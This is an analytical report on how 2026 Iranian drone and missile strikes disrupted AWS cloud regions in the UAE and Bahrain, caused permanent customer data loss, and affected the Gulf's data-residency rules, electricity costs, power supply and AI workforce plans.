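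These percentages are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that zones fail independently. A military attack breaks that assumption, because an enemy that has hit one zone may well hit the next. If the chance of an attack that disables two zones is 1% a year, the chance of losing two zones is at least 1%, more than 30 times the earlier figure. Better generators would not reduce this risk, and a fourth zone nearby would help only if the attacker missed it.

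AWS's guide lists the shared dangers that AWS designs its zones to withstand: power and water failures, cut cables, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. It does not list military attack. A distance of 100 km will usually keep one flood or fire from reaching two zones, but it offers little protection from drones that have already crossed the Gulf.

### How the UAE region failed

The design worked at first. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a monitoring company's copy of the AWS notices, can be used to reconstruct the failure almost hour by hour. After the first strike on 1 March, firefighters shut off the power to the burning data centre, including the backup generators that would have kept it running through an ordinary power cut. That disabled the zone AWS calls mec1-az2. S3 kept working normally, and within about two and a half hours most AWS services had moved their traffic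 to the other two zones.

Many customers were trying to rebuild their systems in those zones at once, so new servers took longer to start and some types ran short. A related fault stopped customers from moving internet addresses from their failed servers to new ones, and AWS did not fully fix it until early the next morning.

A second zone, mec1-az3, lost power about 17 hours after the first errors, although Christian describes the strikes as simultaneous. During those hours, customers could still read their S3 files and copy them abroad. But on the first day AWS mainly advised them to use another zone in the UAE, and anyone who moved to mec1-az3 lost service again.

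With two zones down, S3 began to fail across the region. Many other AWS services depend on S3 and on a database service called DynamoDB, so they had problems too. Existing servers in the third zone, mec1-az1, kept running, but nobody could start new ones anywhere in the region. The website and command-line tools that customers use to control their systems also broke down while AWS was urging customers to move those systems out of the region.

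AWS could work around some of the damage with software. By 3 March, customers could save new files in S3 and read them back. Many older files remained unavailable until AWS could restore the damaged equipment, probably because the surviving zone did not hold enough of each file to reconstruct it.

The physical repairs were much slower. AWS had to deal with structural and water damage, repair the power and cooling systems, get permission from the local authorities, and make sure the sites were safe for its staff while the war continued. It estimated on 1 March that recovery would take "multiple hours", and on 2 March that it would take "at least a day". Early on 3 March it said only that recovery would be "prolonged", and it soon strongly recommended that customers throughout the Middle East move their work to the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific.

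### Who lost service

Christian reports that the outages significantly disrupted three of the UAE's major banks (Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank) and the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan. Careem, a taxi and food delivery app, also went down. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* describes residents who could not pay for a taxi, order food or check their bank balance on the Monday morning.

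Software companies that ran their own products on AWS published more detailed records, which show how much a copy in another region was worth:

- Kong, whose software manages traffic between computer programs, switched its Middle East service to another region and restored it on 2 March, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026).
- The database company MongoDB told customers with copies in several regions to expect little or no effect. Databases that existed only in the UAE region might be completely unavailable, MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) warned.
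- Customers of the data analysis company Snowflake could lose the ability to sign in or run queries. Snowflake's *AWS* (2026) advised those who already had a copy elsewhere to switch to it.
- The monitoring company Grafana lost its whole UAE service. Grafana's *Complete outage in prod-me-central-1* (2026) told customers who could not wait to start again in another region.

In Bahrain, the attack on 2 March took down only one zone. AWS advised customers that day to copy their data out of the region if they could, according to Pingoru's copy of the notices. Customers had about three weeks before the next disruption. By 26 March, MongoDB's customers could no longer make changes to their databases in Bahrain. By 1 April, the databases had stopped working, and customers could neither move them to another region nor restore them from backups held in Bahrain. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes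 on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, dates the loss of a second zone to April, but MongoDB's record suggests the region was already failing in late March.

The Bahraini government was especially exposed because it had been moving its work to the cloud since 2017. More than 85 per cent of its computing work was there, according to a 2025 AWS blog post cited in AFP's *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). On 24 March AFP's journalists found that the government's portal for online procedures was inaccessible, and the country's main telecoms company apologised to customers for a "technical problem". AFP did not establish that the AWS failure caused either problem, though it is the most likely explanation for the portal outage. Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority (iGA, 2026) reported on 15 April that it was providing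 more than 900 services online.

The Bahrain disruption also affected people outside the Gulf. SadaPay, a Pakistani payment app, was down for several days until 27 March, according to HUM News English's *Bahrain strike disrupts AWS, SadaPay restores services after days-long outage* (2026). Its users could not make transfers, pay bills or use their cards, although the company said their money was safe. The Gulf states hoped to sell to nearby countries that have few large data centres of their own, and outages like this one could hurt those sales.

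### The data AWS could not recover

On 30 April AWS said restoring its services in Bahrain and the UAE would take several months. It had also stopped billing customers there, Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported. According to MongoDB's log, its customers' databases in the UAE still had serious problems in June, and those in Bahrain were still not working.

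AWS announced the permanent losses on 15 September, in a separate notice for each region. In the UAE, it could not restore data and other resources that customers had kept only in mec1-az2, the first zone to fail. In Bahrain, it could not restore anything that customers had kept only in that region. The damage there had spread across several zones and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain*.

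| Part of the AWS network | Condition in early March | Position on 15 September |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, mec1-az1 | Running, with some services disrupted | Recovery work continuing |
| UAE, mec1-az2 | Out of service from 1 March | Data held only here is lost |
| UAE, mec1-az3 | Out of service from 2 March | Recovery work continuing |
| Bahrain, all zones | One zone out of service from 2 March | Data held only in this region is lost |

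The Bahrain loss is the more serious failure of the multi-zone design. A customer in the UAE could have avoided permanent loss by keeping a second copy in another zone, provided AWS can recover the data left in the other two zones. In Bahrain, a customer who followed the standard advice and paid for copies in every zone could still have lost all its data there.

AWS has not disclosed how much data it lost or how many customers were affected. It did say that most customers had been able to resume work in other regions by using backups or copying data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). This suggests that only a minority of customers lost data, but a customer can resume work without recovering all its old records.

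It is also unclear when the Bahrain data became unrecoverable. In early April, MongoDB was already telling customers that they could not recover data held only there. AWS might still have salvaged some of it from the damaged sites, but the July missile strikes probably made that harder.

News coverage of the notices sometimes blurred the difference between losing data and closing a region. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reported that AWS could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* presented the advice to leave as new, but AWS had been giving it since March. Only the permanent loss of some data was new. AWS has not said that it is leaving either country. It is replacing equipment in the UAE and promised an update on services there "in the coming months",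 and one on Bahrain in early 2027. It gave no reopening date for either region.

Permanent data loss matters less for the large AI sites the Gulf states want to build than for banks and governments. A finished AI model rarely changes, and its owner can keep copies in many places. If a missile destroyed a data centre that only ran such a model, the owner would lose expensive chips and the ability to serve customers from that site, but not the model. Training is more exposed, because the owner would also lose any work since the last saved copy. The owner would still need spare chips elsewhere to carry on, and a large AI site is much harder to replace at short notice than a few rented servers.

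### Rules that keep data inside a country

Copies in another region would have protected customers from these losses, but keeping them would have been illegal for some customers. The UAE and Saudi Arabia require certain data to stay in the country, mainly to strengthen security and national control, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank. Gulf states are usually strict about bank customers' data in particular. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) notes that international banks often complain about having to duplicate their data storage across the region.

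AWS has only one region in the UAE and one in Bahrain, so a customer in either country who wants a copy in a second AWS region has to store it abroad. This is legal if the rules only require one copy to stay in the country, but not if they ban sending data abroad. A bank could legally keep its second copy with another cloud company in the same country. That would protect it from a fault at AWS but much less from a war, and Iran had also threatened Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

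Christian writes that customers under such rules could not legally move their data to a working region and had to wait. By 10 March, however, the UAE's central bank had issued short-term "no-objection certificates" that let banks move some data abroad, Semafor reported, citing *The Banker*. Unlock Blockchain adds that the central bank approved requests case by case and did not specify which countries banks should use. Executives at two banks said that institutions had asked for this option as a precaution, even if the strikes had not affected their systems.

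This was a limited change, since the certificates were temporary and applied to banks, and no other Gulf state had made a similar move by 10 March. The UAE central bank also launched a "sovereign financial cloud" with Core42, G42's cloud company, which could keep more of the data held by the institutions it licenses in the country. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect the project to make firms reconsider their whole approach to cloud services and outsourcing. A national system like this gives regulators closer oversight, but it would need a copy outside the country to survive damage like that suffered by AWS in Bahrain.

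Ukraine's parliament lifted a ban on government use of cloud storage shortly before Russia invaded in February 2022. ORF Middle East reports that this allowed companies including Amazon and Microsoft to move data abroad before Russian forces attacked the data centres that had held it. Permission granted after a strike is much less useful, because a bank cannot copy files from a data centre that has lost power. ORF Middle East therefore proposes that Gulf governments approve emergency data transfers to allied countries, including continuous copying, in advance.

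The Gulf states could lose some business from such a change, because their data rules had encouraged cloud companies to build locally. If governments allowed only backup copies to leave the country, most of the local demand would remain. But if banks could also run their everyday systems from Europe, some might decide they no longer needed a local data centre.

A "data embassy" is an arrangement in which a government stores data abroad and the host country agrees that the data remains under that government's law. Estonia has one in Luxembourg. In early March Semafor reported that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were exploring similar arrangements. It also quoted Jesse Marks, head of the advisory firm Rihla, who recommended contracts that would let critical AI systems move to allied countries "within minutes of a disruption". This would be possible only if the data were already in those countries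 and somebody had paid to keep enough chips free.

Before the war, Bahrain saw data embassies mainly as a way to attract foreign data. A 2018 law lets foreign parties keep legal control over data they store in the kingdom's cloud data centres. On 2 February 2026, four weeks before the first strikes, Bahrain announced that it would apply the law to Bermuda, according to iGA's *In line with the Visit of the Prime Minister of Bermuda* (2026). The announcement does not show that Bermuda had moved any data by then. The law could settle whose courts had authority over the data but could not protect the data centres from attack, so foreign governments now have good reason to ask for a second copy outside Bahrain.

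RUSI argues that the strikes weaken the case that a country must store its data at home to control it, and cites Ukraine and Estonia in support. It also sees a problem with relying on American cloud companies for safety, because they are now targets. A country that hosts another state's data would have to accept some of that risk. A Gulf government would therefore be safer keeping a copy of its data in Europe or East Asia, well beyond the range of Iran's drones, than in a neighbouring Gulf state.

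## What the war did to the Gulf's cheap energy

Gulf governments set the price data centres pay for electricity, and Dubai's published charges, at least, reflect little of the rise in oil prices. About three months into the war, The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom* reported that cheap power was "no longer guaranteed" for large industrial users such as data centres, even in energy-rich states. Its main evidence was a rise in the oil price from about $72 to nearly $120 a barrel and a 30% rise in what UAE consumers paid for "gas", neither of which is a measure of electricity prices.

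### How Gulf governments set the price

Gulf governments sell gas cheaply to power producers, which greatly reduces the cost of electricity. In a modern gas-fired power station, each extra dollar per million British thermal units (mmBtu) of gas adds about 0.6 US cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour (kWh). If, for example, exported gas sold for $12 per mmBtu and the state sold the same gas to generators for $2, the discount would take about 6 cents off each kWh, a large saving for a data centre. Saudi Arabia also burns oil for power. Middle East Eye reports that crude and fuel oil provide a little more than a third of its electricity, gas about 60% and solar only about 2%.

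The very low Saudi prices of 1.1 cents per kWh for solar and 1.3 cents for wind are what the state's power buyer pays plant owners. A data centre usually cannot get these prices. In the United States and Europe, hyperscalers often sign long contracts directly with a solar or wind farm. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that Middle Eastern rules generally do not allow this, so operators have to build their own generation or buy from a state-backed supplier. Cheap solar lowers that supplier's average cost, and the government decides how much of the saving to pass on.

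Dubai and Abu Dhabi, the two largest emirates of the UAE, set their electricity prices separately. A large industrial customer in Dubai pays 38 fils (0.38 dirhams, or about 10 US cents) per kWh for most of its electricity, according to *Slab Tariff*, the price list of the emirate's utility, DEWA. A fuel surcharge of 6 fils brings that to 44 fils, or 12 cents, before tax.

Electricity is cheaper in Abu Dhabi. In 2024 its distribution company, ADDC, charged industrial customers above 1 MW 27 fils per kWh for most of the year and 36.6 fils between 10 am and 10 pm from June to September. A data centre running steadily all year would have paid an average of 28.6 fils, or 7.8 cents, per kWh. An ADDC price list from around the same time shows a commercial rate of 20 fils, or 5.4 cents. ADDC lists a separate fixed tariff for the largest sites, which connect directly to the high-voltage transmission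 network.

Abu Dhabi also plans a special tariff for data centres. According to MENA TECH's *Abu Dhabi plans dedicated power tariff for AI data centers*, the emirate wants the price to be internationally competitive but also "cost-reflective", meaning that data centres would pay what it costs to supply them, without a subsidy from households. Abu Dhabi can meet both aims only while it can generate power cheaply. If the new tariff followed fuel costs closely, data centres would lose some of the protection that a fixed price gives them.

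### The oil and gas shock

Brent crude, the main international benchmark for oil, cost about $72 a barrel before the war. *The Fuel Derivatives Pricing Committee announces fuel prices* (2026), from Jordan's Ministry of Energy and Mineral Resources, gives average Brent prices of $102 in March and $120 in April, so by this measure the peak was at least $120. These are probably prices for immediate delivery, which can rise above futures prices when supplies are short.

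After that, the oil price largely followed the diplomacy. Brent fell on 15 June after American and Iranian officials agreed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz (Swagath, 2026, *Brent crude falls after US and Iran agree on Strait of Hormuz*). By 25 June it had returned to its pre-war level (Ramadan, Morgan and Zengerle, 2026, *Oil back to pre-war levels as Hormuz traffic rebounds*). The deal then collapsed, and on 30 October the December Brent contract closed at $117.64, the highest close since April (EconoTimes, 2026, *December Brent Posts Highest Close Since April Amid Oman Tanker Attack*).

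Oil prices had come back down by early December, even though tankers were still hitting mines. Ship & Bunker's *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist* (2026) gives a price of $93.18 on 3 December, about 30% above the pre-war level. Some tankers were crossing the strait at night with their tracking systems switched off and transferring their oil to other ships outside it. Pan (2026) reported in *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* that the Gulf's oil exports in November were still above 80% of their pre-war level, and that analysts at the bank ING expected a growing surplus in 2027.

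The damage to gas exports will last longer. Repairs to the liquefaction plants at Ras Laffan in Qatar, which turn gas into liquid for shipping, could take three to five years, according to *The Iran War and the Gulf's Clean Energy Ambitions*, an article from AGSI, a Washington think tank on the Gulf. Qatar has lost a great deal of export revenue, but the damage to these plants does not in itself make it more expensive for the country to generate power from its own gas.

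Attacks on plants that serve the home market are a more direct threat to cheap electricity. By early April, Iran had hit the Habshan gas plant in the UAE and two power and desalination plants in Kuwait, The National (2026) reported. Soliman, writing for the Middle East Institute, found that such attacks had not caused lasting disruption to the Gulf's cheap generation, but he did not rule it out.

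### How much of the shock reached electricity bills

The 30% rise in UAE "gas" prices was almost certainly for petrol, which Americans call gas. The highest grade of petrol rose from 2.59 to 3.39 dirhams a litre, an increase of 31% (Borbon and Varghese, 2026, *UAE announces petrol and diesel prices for April 2026*). Diesel rose by 72%. Data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, so a long outage would have become more expensive, but neither increase affects the price of grid electricity.

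Dubai's fuel surcharge is a better test, because it is the part of the bill that the emirate adjusts when its power stations' fuel costs change. The surcharge was 5 fils per kWh from December 2020, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Supreme Council of Energy reduces fuel surcharge* (2020). In July 2026, more than four months into the war, it was 6 fils, according to Chambers. Even if the war caused the whole increase, it added only 1 fil to a price of about 43 fils, or a little over 2%.

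This fits how Dubai's utility has explained its pricing. In 2015, after oil had fallen from $115 to $45 a barrel, its head, Saeed Al Tayer, told Emirates 24/7 that the tariff did not change with the oil price because about 98% of Dubai's electricity came from gas. But Emirates 24/7's *Electricity and water rates to go up from Jan* reported that Dubai raised its tariffs in 2011 because world fuel prices, especially for gas, had gone up. A government can hold prices steady through a short shock and still raise them if its costs stay high for years.

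When the electricity tariff stays fixed, the state bears the cost of the shock. An oil-fired power station generates roughly 600 kWh from a barrel of oil. At $72 a barrel, Saudi Arabia gives up about 12 cents of export revenue for each kWh it generates this way, and at $120 it gives up 20 cents. How long the Gulf governments can afford this depends on their budgets, which the war has also hurt.

That calculation assumes the kingdom could have sold the barrel abroad. Saudi Arabia can send oil by pipeline to the Red Sea, but once the pipeline is full, any extra oil has no better use than fuelling local power stations. David Bellman of the data company SynMax similarly argued in EnterpriseAM's *The AI race continues at full speed in the GCC* that the closed strait "makes power even cheaper inside the Gulf" because energy products cannot get out.

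Bellman's argument works for fuel that producers can store or keep pumping, but much of the Gulf's gas comes out of the ground together with oil. If a country cannot export its oil and its storage tanks fill up, it has to shut down oil wells, and it loses the gas from those wells too. MEES, an energy newsletter, reports that this happened after the strait closed. All the Gulf states except Qatar depend on large amounts of this gas for electricity, according to The National (2026), which warned in March that some might have to choose between closing factories and rationing power. It described Kuwait as especially vulnerable, while the UAE's nuclear and solar plants put it in a stronger position. In most of the Gulf, a long closure of the strait therefore exposes data centres to a greater risk of power shortages than of higher electricity prices.

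The war also slowed the construction of new solar plants, because the Gulf imports nearly all its panels and batteries by sea. The UAE imported about 100 MW of panels a month between March and June, down from an average of 785 MW in 2025, according to Salaam Gateway's *Gulf solar imports plunge up to 90%*. Saudi imports fell by 81%. The article also reports that projects could be three to twelve months late. The effect on cost looks much smaller. Zawya reported that building solar plants in the Middle East would cost up to 3% more, which would raise a price of 1.1 cents per kWh to about 1.13 cents at most.

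Banks were still willing to lend for at least one very large project. In mid-July the Abu Dhabi company Masdar raised $5 billion from 13 banks for a 5.2 GW solar plant with a 19 GWh battery. The size of the plant and its battery match the project Masdar is building in Abu Dhabi, mainly to supply data centres, so AGSI seems to be mistaken in describing all the assets involved as outside the war zone.

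Some of the Gulf's competitors had no such protection. In Singapore, which depends on imported gas, commercial electricity rose from $0.19 to $0.25 per kWh between February and May, according to BowerGroupAsia's *Indo-Pacific Power Sector Shows Resilience Amid Energy Crunch*. Electricity prices for data centres in Malaysia also rose. The war therefore probably increased the Gulf's price advantage over Asian countries that import their fuel, at least for a time.

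### What a gigawatt of computers costs to run

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. In a cool climate, a data centre can remove much of that heat by drawing in outside air. In a Gulf summer, the outside air is hotter than the servers can tolerate, so the operator has to run chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. Cooling by evaporating water takes less electricity, but desalinating the water uses a lot of energy. The extra energy needed for cooling is the main reason the average PUE is 1.8 in the Gulf, compared with 1.54 worldwide.

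Computers that draw 1 GW all year use 8.76 billion kWh. In the Gulf, at a PUE of 1.8, the whole site would use 15.8 billion kWh, which would cost about $1.7 billion at $0.11 per kWh. In Europe, at a PUE of 1.54, a site with the same computers would use 13.5 billion kWh, which would cost about $3.4 billion at $0.25 per kWh. The Gulf price would have to nearly double, to about $0.21 per kWh, before the two bills were equal.

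A new AI data centre in the Gulf should be more efficient than the regional average, which includes older buildings. Alexander notes that liquid cooling can cut the power used for cooling by about 40%, and Khazna told Petroleum Economist that its chillers use 70% less energy than traditional systems. Each 0.1 reduction in PUE would save this site about $96 million a year at $0.11 per kWh. But newer buildings in Europe and the United States are also more efficient than average, so better technology may not close the gap.

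The Next Web puts industrial power at about $0.11 per kWh in "Gulf markets" and $0.25–0.40 in parts of Europe. Market Briefs describes the $0.11 as the UAE's price alone. That figure probably comes from *United Arab Emirates electricity prices* on the data site GlobalPetrolPrices, which lists $0.110 for UAE businesses in June 2025. The listed price is based on rates in Abu Dhabi and Dubai and includes taxes and network charges. By this measure, UAE businesses paid 28% less than the world average but about 5% more than the average in Asia.

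The $0.11 figure is probably too high for the largest projects. It falls between the industrial rates of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and the 5 GW campus is in Abu Dhabi, where power is cheaper. Oxford Economics puts industrial tariffs in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi at $0.05–0.07. PwC's *Unlocking the data centre opportunity in the Middle East* gives $0.05–0.06 for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and $0.09–0.15 for the United States.

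| Location and source of price | Price per kWh | PUE | Annual bill for 1 GW of computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia and UAE (PwC) | $0.05–0.06 | 1.8 | $0.8–0.9 billion |
| Abu Dhabi, industrial rate in 2024 (ADDC) | $0.078 | 1.8 | $1.2 billion |
| UAE, business rate in 2025 (GlobalPetrolPrices) | $0.11 | 1.8 | $1.7 billion |
| United States (PwC) | $0.09–0.15 | 1.54 | $1.2–2.0 billion |
| Parts of Europe (The Next Web) | $0.25–0.40 | 1.54 | $3.4–5.4 billion |

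The comparison with the United States matters most, because the companies the Gulf wants as tenants can also build at home. In an April note reported by Tom's Hardware, Adrian Cox of Deutsche Bank ranked Saudi Arabia and the UAE third and fourth among the most attractive places to develop data centres, behind Virginia and Texas.

The Gulf's advantage over the United States is much smaller and depends on which tariff is right. Because a Gulf site needs more cooling, it has to pay less than 7.7 cents per kWh to beat an American site that pays 9 cents. PwC's Gulf prices are clearly below 7.7 cents, but Abu Dhabi's industrial rate for 2024 is almost exactly that. At 11 cents, the Gulf site would cost about $500 million a year more than the cheapest American one, though still less than an American site that paid 15 cents. A tariff increase that hardly mattered in a comparison with Europe could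 therefore eliminate the Gulf's advantage over an American state with cheap power.

### Power compared with chips and buildings

The chips and buildings of an AI data centre cost far more than its electricity. The midpoint of Soliman's estimate for a gigawatt is $40 billion, or $8 billion a year over five years, before interest. Five years is a reasonable life for the chips but short for the buildings, so this somewhat overstates the annual cost. Alexander's lower estimate would make electricity a larger share of the total.

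On these assumptions, a site paying PwC's Gulf price of about 5.5 cents saves around $750 million a year compared with an American site paying 12 cents. That is about 8% of the American site's combined annual cost for power, chips and buildings. The saving is substantial, but a company could easily give it up for other reasons. If the Gulf site pays 11 cents, the saving disappears.

Opening a data centre on time can be worth more than cheap power. If a company has already bought its chips, the $40 billion investment loses about $670 million in value for every month the site stands idle, so a five-week delay would cancel a year's saving on electricity. Some companies' choices are consistent with this. According to The Next Web, Elon Musk's xAI is spending $2.8 billion on gas turbines because it could not get clean energy fast enough. Before the war, the Gulf's ability to connect a large site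 quickly was probably worth at least as much to an American company as its low electricity price.

Electricity prices become decisive when they differ greatly between countries. OpenAI paused its Stargate project in the United Kingdom, where industrial electricity costs more than four times as much as in the United States. At four times the mid-range US price, power for 1 GW of computers would cost about $6.5 billion a year, almost as much as the chips and buildings. The Gulf can still be a strong alternative to countries with such high prices.

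The war threatens the Gulf's position more through other costs than through the electricity tariff. If stronger buildings, air defence and insurance added 10% to a site's $8 billion annual cost, the extra $800 million would exceed the saving on electricity compared with the United States, even if Gulf governments never raised the price of power.

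## Power supply, skilled workers and use of AI in the UAE

TradeArabia's *GCC's $93bn AI build-out to be 'decided by deployment not capital'* (2026) reports an argument that powering, housing and operating the machines is now a bigger obstacle to the Gulf's AI plans than obtaining money and chips. The argument seems to come from Submer, which sells cooling systems for data centres and would benefit if people believed it. But nine days earlier, officials and technology executives had made a similar point at a conference, saying that the pace of building in the UAE would depend on how well planners coordinated power, security and system design, according to TradeArabia's *UAE’s AI build-out 'depends on a united approach to power, security'* (2026). Al Jaafari (2026), in *The missing piece in Dubai's AI strategy is talent*, instead blamed a shortage of experienced engineers.

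### Electricity for a 5 GW campus

If the Abu Dhabi campus ran at its full 5 GW all year, it would use about 44 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, where 1 TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, puts this at a quarter of the country's current demand. This is consistent with Wood Mackenzie's *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030*, which puts national demand at 173 TWh in 2025.

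The 44 TWh figure is too low if the 5 GW covers only the computers. *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a promotional article from ACN Newswire, adds cooling at a PUE of 1.18, the value it gives for new desert sites, and gets about 52 TWh. But chips rarely run at full power every hour, and at an average load of 70%, a 5 GW site would use 31 TWh.

Under the plan, nuclear, solar and gas plants would power the campus. The Barakah nuclear plant has little electricity to spare, because homes, offices and factories already use what it generates. Its four reactors produced 39 TWh in 2024, or 23% of the UAE's electricity, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026). Even Barakah's entire output would not quite power the full campus. The UAE has not approved any more reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *United Arab Emirates*, and Barakah's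 first reactor took about eight years to build.

According to Masdar (2026), its $6.1 billion solar plant will add 1 GW of supply day and night, using 5.2 GW of panels and a 19 GWh battery. The plant needs so many panels because panels produce nothing at night and less than their rated power for most of the day. If they average a quarter of their rated power, which is reasonable for a desert, they will generate about 31 GWh a day. A steady 1 GW takes 24 GWh a day, which leaves a margin for battery losses and dusty days. In August, The National's *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (2026) still gave 2027 as the plant's starting date, although the wartime fall in panel imports could delay it.

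Running the whole campus this way would take five such projects, with 26 GW of panels and 95 GWh of batteries. At Masdar's price they would cost about $30 billion, which is small compared with the cost of 5 GW of chips and buildings. Construction capacity is a bigger obstacle than cost. *UAE's clean energy capacity to exceed 22GW by 2031* (Rahman, 2025) reports a forecast of just over 22 GW of clean capacity nationwide by that year, which the campus would have to share with all the country's other electricity users.

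Gas would therefore have to supply much of the rest. EWEC, the state company that buys Abu Dhabi's power, has a 24-year contract with the 1 GW Al Dhafra gas plant. Chambers reports that the developers are building it quickly to supply data centres. TAQA and EWEC, the companies behind the project, say it will also support Masdar's solar plant, so it may partly back up the same gigawatt. EWEC has also called for 2.6 GW of simple gas turbines by 2027 and 2.5 GW of more efficient gas plants by 2028 to meet peak demand across its system. Al Dhafra may be part of the 2.6 GW.

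| Source | Capacity | Possible output in a year | Availability to the campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah nuclear plant | 5.6 GW | about 40 TWh | Running, but other customers use the power |
| Masdar solar and battery project | 5.2 GW of panels | 8.8 TWh | Due in 2027, mainly for data centres |
| Al Dhafra gas plant | 1 GW | up to 8.8 TWh | In development for data centres |
| Other new gas plants (EWEC) | up to 5.1 GW | up to 45 TWh | Planned for 2027–28, for the whole system |

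On paper, the solar project and Al Dhafra can power the 1 GW of Stargate UAE. The other 4 GW of the campus has no comparable supply. Modern gas plants supplying it would burn about 0.2 quadrillion British thermal units a year, which would raise the UAE's gas consumption by roughly 8% from its 2024 level. The country consumed 2.7 quadrillion that year and produced 2.2, according to the EIA. It imports the difference, mostly by pipeline from Qatar, so a campus that ran largely on gas would make the UAE more dependent on Qatar.

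### What the grid forecasts assumed

In 2023, before Abu Dhabi had announced the campus, EWEC expected peak demand on its system to rise from 16.4 GW in 2022 to 24.3 GW in 2030, according to MEES. A further 5 GW for the campus would bring the peak to more than 29 GW. Abu Dhabi has about 25 GW of generating capacity today, including some solar, which produces no power after dark. The campus would strain the system mainly in summer, when air conditioning already pushes demand to its highest. In winter, many gas plants have spare capacity.

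Abdulaziz Alobaidli, a director general at Abu Dhabi's Department of Energy, told The National that the emirate would double its capacity to 50 GW by 2050 and invest more than 300 billion dirhams (about $82 billion) in its utilities. Spread evenly, the added capacity is about 1 GW a year. The campus would take up five years of that growth, and the new capacity also has to serve a rising population and new industry.

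Wood Mackenzie expects the UAE's data centres to use just over 6 TWh in 2030, up from 3 TWh in 2025. The extra 3 TWh would run about 340 MW of equipment around the clock, a third of Stargate UAE alone. The forecast may leave out most of Stargate. Wood Mackenzie describes the project as a $1.5 billion joint venture between Microsoft and G42, apparently confusing it with Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42. ACN Newswire claims that the forecast counted only ordinary rented data centres, but cites no evidence. Chambers accepts that data centres could use far more than 6 TWh, in which case Abu Dhabi might need additional gas turbines.

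Wood Mackenzie expects the UAE's electricity demand to grow by 52 TWh between 2025 and 2040, and the full campus would use 44 TWh of that growth. The campus's owners cannot contract directly with a solar farm, so they can do little to speed up supply themselves.

### Attacks on power and gas plants

The war damaged some of the UAE's existing energy supply. On 17 May a drone hit an electrical generator at the Barakah nuclear plant, outside the inner security fence. The strike started a fire and cut the outside power supply to one reactor, which relied on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). A nuclear plant needs electricity to keep its fuel cool, and this was the first known case of a military attack cutting the outside supply to a working commercial reactor. Operators restored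 the outside supply the next day, according to UN News' *UN underscores protection of nuclear sites following drone strike on Emirati plant* (2026). UAE officials said the drones came from Iraq and that they suspected militias allied with Iran, but nobody has independently confirmed who launched them.

The strike did not cause a power shortage. But all four reactors are on one site, so an attack that shut them all down would cut the country's electricity supply by nearly a quarter at once.

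The damage to the Habshan gas complex has lasted longer. Debris from intercepted missiles and drones started fires there and halted production at least three times. In May the complex was running at 60% of capacity, and its operator hoped to reach 80% by the end of 2026 and 100% in 2027, according to Oman Observer's *UAE's main gas complex to resume full capacity next year after attacks* (2026). The repairs should therefore finish around the time the new power plants start to need gas. In March, imports from Qatar and a partial restart at Habshan kept the gas network fully supplied, according to a source in bne IntelliNews' *ADNOC restarts Habshan gas plant while LNG export disruptions continue*.

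Alobaidli said in August that the war had not interrupted Abu Dhabi's power or water or damaged any of its assets. He was presumably not counting Barakah's generator or Habshan, which belong to other state companies. His claim about uninterrupted supply is more convincing, and MEES also judged the UAE relatively secure among the Gulf states. So far, the war has left existing service largely intact and has mainly threatened the growth in supply that the campus needs.

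### The UAE's dependence on foreign engineers

Foreigners make up about 90% of the UAE's population, and the country recruits most of its AI specialists abroad. In 2025 it gained a net 4.4 AI professionals per 10,000 LinkedIn members, the second-highest rate in the world after Luxembourg, according to Stanford University figures in The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026). The rate was 1.22 in the United States and 1.04 in Britain. The article appeared in June 2026, but all the migration it describes took place before the war.

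The UAE's AI workforce is still small by global standards, despite a fast inflow of workers. Alexander cites an index that puts the UAE and Saudi Arabia's combined share of the world's AI workers at only 1.1%, though this is well above their share of the world's population. The UAE has yet to reach the top tier of AI engineering centres, according to an Atlantic Council report cited in DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026).

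The government changed its visa rules to encourage foreign workers to stay longer. Most have to leave if they lose their job, but a Golden Visa lets its holder live in the country long term without a job. The UAE's AI minister set up a programme to attract 100,000 computer programmers with these visas.

Employers in the UAE were already short of experienced AI specialists before the war, though the country had plenty of other technology workers. Rest of World's *UAE’s Golden Visa attracts Western tech workers to AI jobs* counts more than 800 AI companies in Dubai and more than 400 in Abu Dhabi, most of them planning to recruit. It also cites a 2024 report from the economy ministry and the law firm Fragomen, which found that most of the country's technology workers were not qualified for specialised AI jobs. One engineer with a master's degree and a year's experience said companies wanted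 four or five years' experience even for entry-level posts.

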